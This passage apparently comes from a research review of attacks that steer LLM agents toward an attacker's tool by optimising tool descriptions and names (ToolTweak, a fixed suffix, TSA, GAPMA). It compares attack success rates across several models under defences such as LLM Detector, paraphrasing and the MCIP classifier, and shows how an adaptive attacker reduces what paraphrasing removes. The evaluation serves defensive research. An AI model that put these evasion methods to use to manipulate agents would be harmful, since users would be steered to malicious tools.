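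The paper doesn't report how often LLM Detector flags honest descriptions. The rate is probably low, since the detector flagged none of TSA's and AMA's descriptions and at most 0.1% of GAPMA's, and the descriptions from these attacks read much like honest ones. But even a low rate can create a lot of work. In a registry with 10,000 honest tools and ten malicious ones, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 100 honest tools along with eight or nine malicious ones.

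The 85.3% probably overstates the protection against an attacker who knows about the detector, because ToolHijacker's gradient-free search does not penalise suspicious wording. TSA's search favours natural wording, and LLM Detector flagged none of its results. That 0% may overstate the attack's ability to evade detection, because Dai and colleagues had used the same detector to judge how long the search should run. A detector not used to make that judgement might catch more.

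### Paraphrasing and an attacker who adapts

A fair test lets both sides respond to each other. If D is a defence that an agent's owner could use, and A is an attack by someone who knows about that defence, the quantity of interest is

$$v = \min_{D}\; \max_{A}\; \text{ASR}(A, D)$$

The attacker picks the most damaging attack against each defence, and the owner picks the defence that keeps that damage lowest. The resulting damage is v. Testing only unsuitable defences gives a value above v, which overstates the attacker's strength. A new defence also looks too strong if it is tested only against an old attack, because v requires the maximum over all attacks in A.

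Sneh and colleagues came closer to this standard when they tested paraphrasing. In this defence, the agent's own model rewrites every tool description in neutral language before choosing a tool. Its instructions are to remove opinions and attempts at manipulation, keep the essential information and add nothing. The tools' names and parameter schemas stay the same. The table shows how often the agent selected the attacker's tool. Without an attack, the agent selected it about 20% of the time.

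| Attack and defence | DeepSeek Chat | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | gpt-oss-20B | Grok 3 Mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suffix, no defence | 68.6% | 56.1% | 76.4% | 89.4% | 38.1% | 61.2% |
| Fixed suffix, paraphrasing | 30.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 22.7% | 20.4% | 32.7% |
| ToolTweak, no defence | 81.6% | 48.6% | 73.6% | 50.7% | 33.9% | 45.9% |
| ToolTweak, paraphrasing | 48.6% | 30.1% | 63.3% | 32.7% | 27.2% | 34.3% |
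| ToolTweak tuned against paraphrasing | 59.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% | 44.8% | 34.4% | 46.7% |

Testing paraphrasing only against the fixed suffix overstates how well it works. It removed 68 to 97% of the suffix's gain over the no-attack rate, but only 19 to 62% of the gain from ToolTweak's existing descriptions, which a model wrote after being told that some systems might reword its text. When ToolTweak ran its search against agents that used paraphrasing, the defence removed at most 37% of the original gain, and none of it on Llama and Qwen.

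Some of the advantage from adapting may be luck. The rates in the last row are again the best of several rounds, whereas the row above comes from retesting descriptions the attacker had already chosen. The two rows differ by 5 to 12 points, and picking the best round could account for several of them. Still, paraphrasing helped on four models even against the adapted attack.

The unchanged names may explain part of the remaining effect, since ToolTweak also optimises names. Replacing them with neutral labels would test this. Sneh and colleagues also found that paraphrasing made the agent's choices more even across the five tools for 88% of the attacked tools on DeepSeek and 60% on Qwen, but only 42% on Llama.

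All five tools in each ToolTweak task could do the job, so the experiment can't show whether paraphrasing deletes details that an agent needs to tell a suitable tool from an unsuitable one. Paraphrasing also can't correct a false claim about coverage or accuracy, and the model may keep such a claim as essential information.

A defence can reduce task completion as well as attack success. In MSB, Zhang and colleagues added MCIP, a classifier trained to recognise risky tool interactions, to all ten agents. Averaged over the 12 attack types, most of which aren't selection hijacking, the ASR fell from 40.35% to 28.69% and task completion fell from 56.50% to 48.91%. On GPT-5, the ASR fell by only 4 points, while task completion fell by 14.
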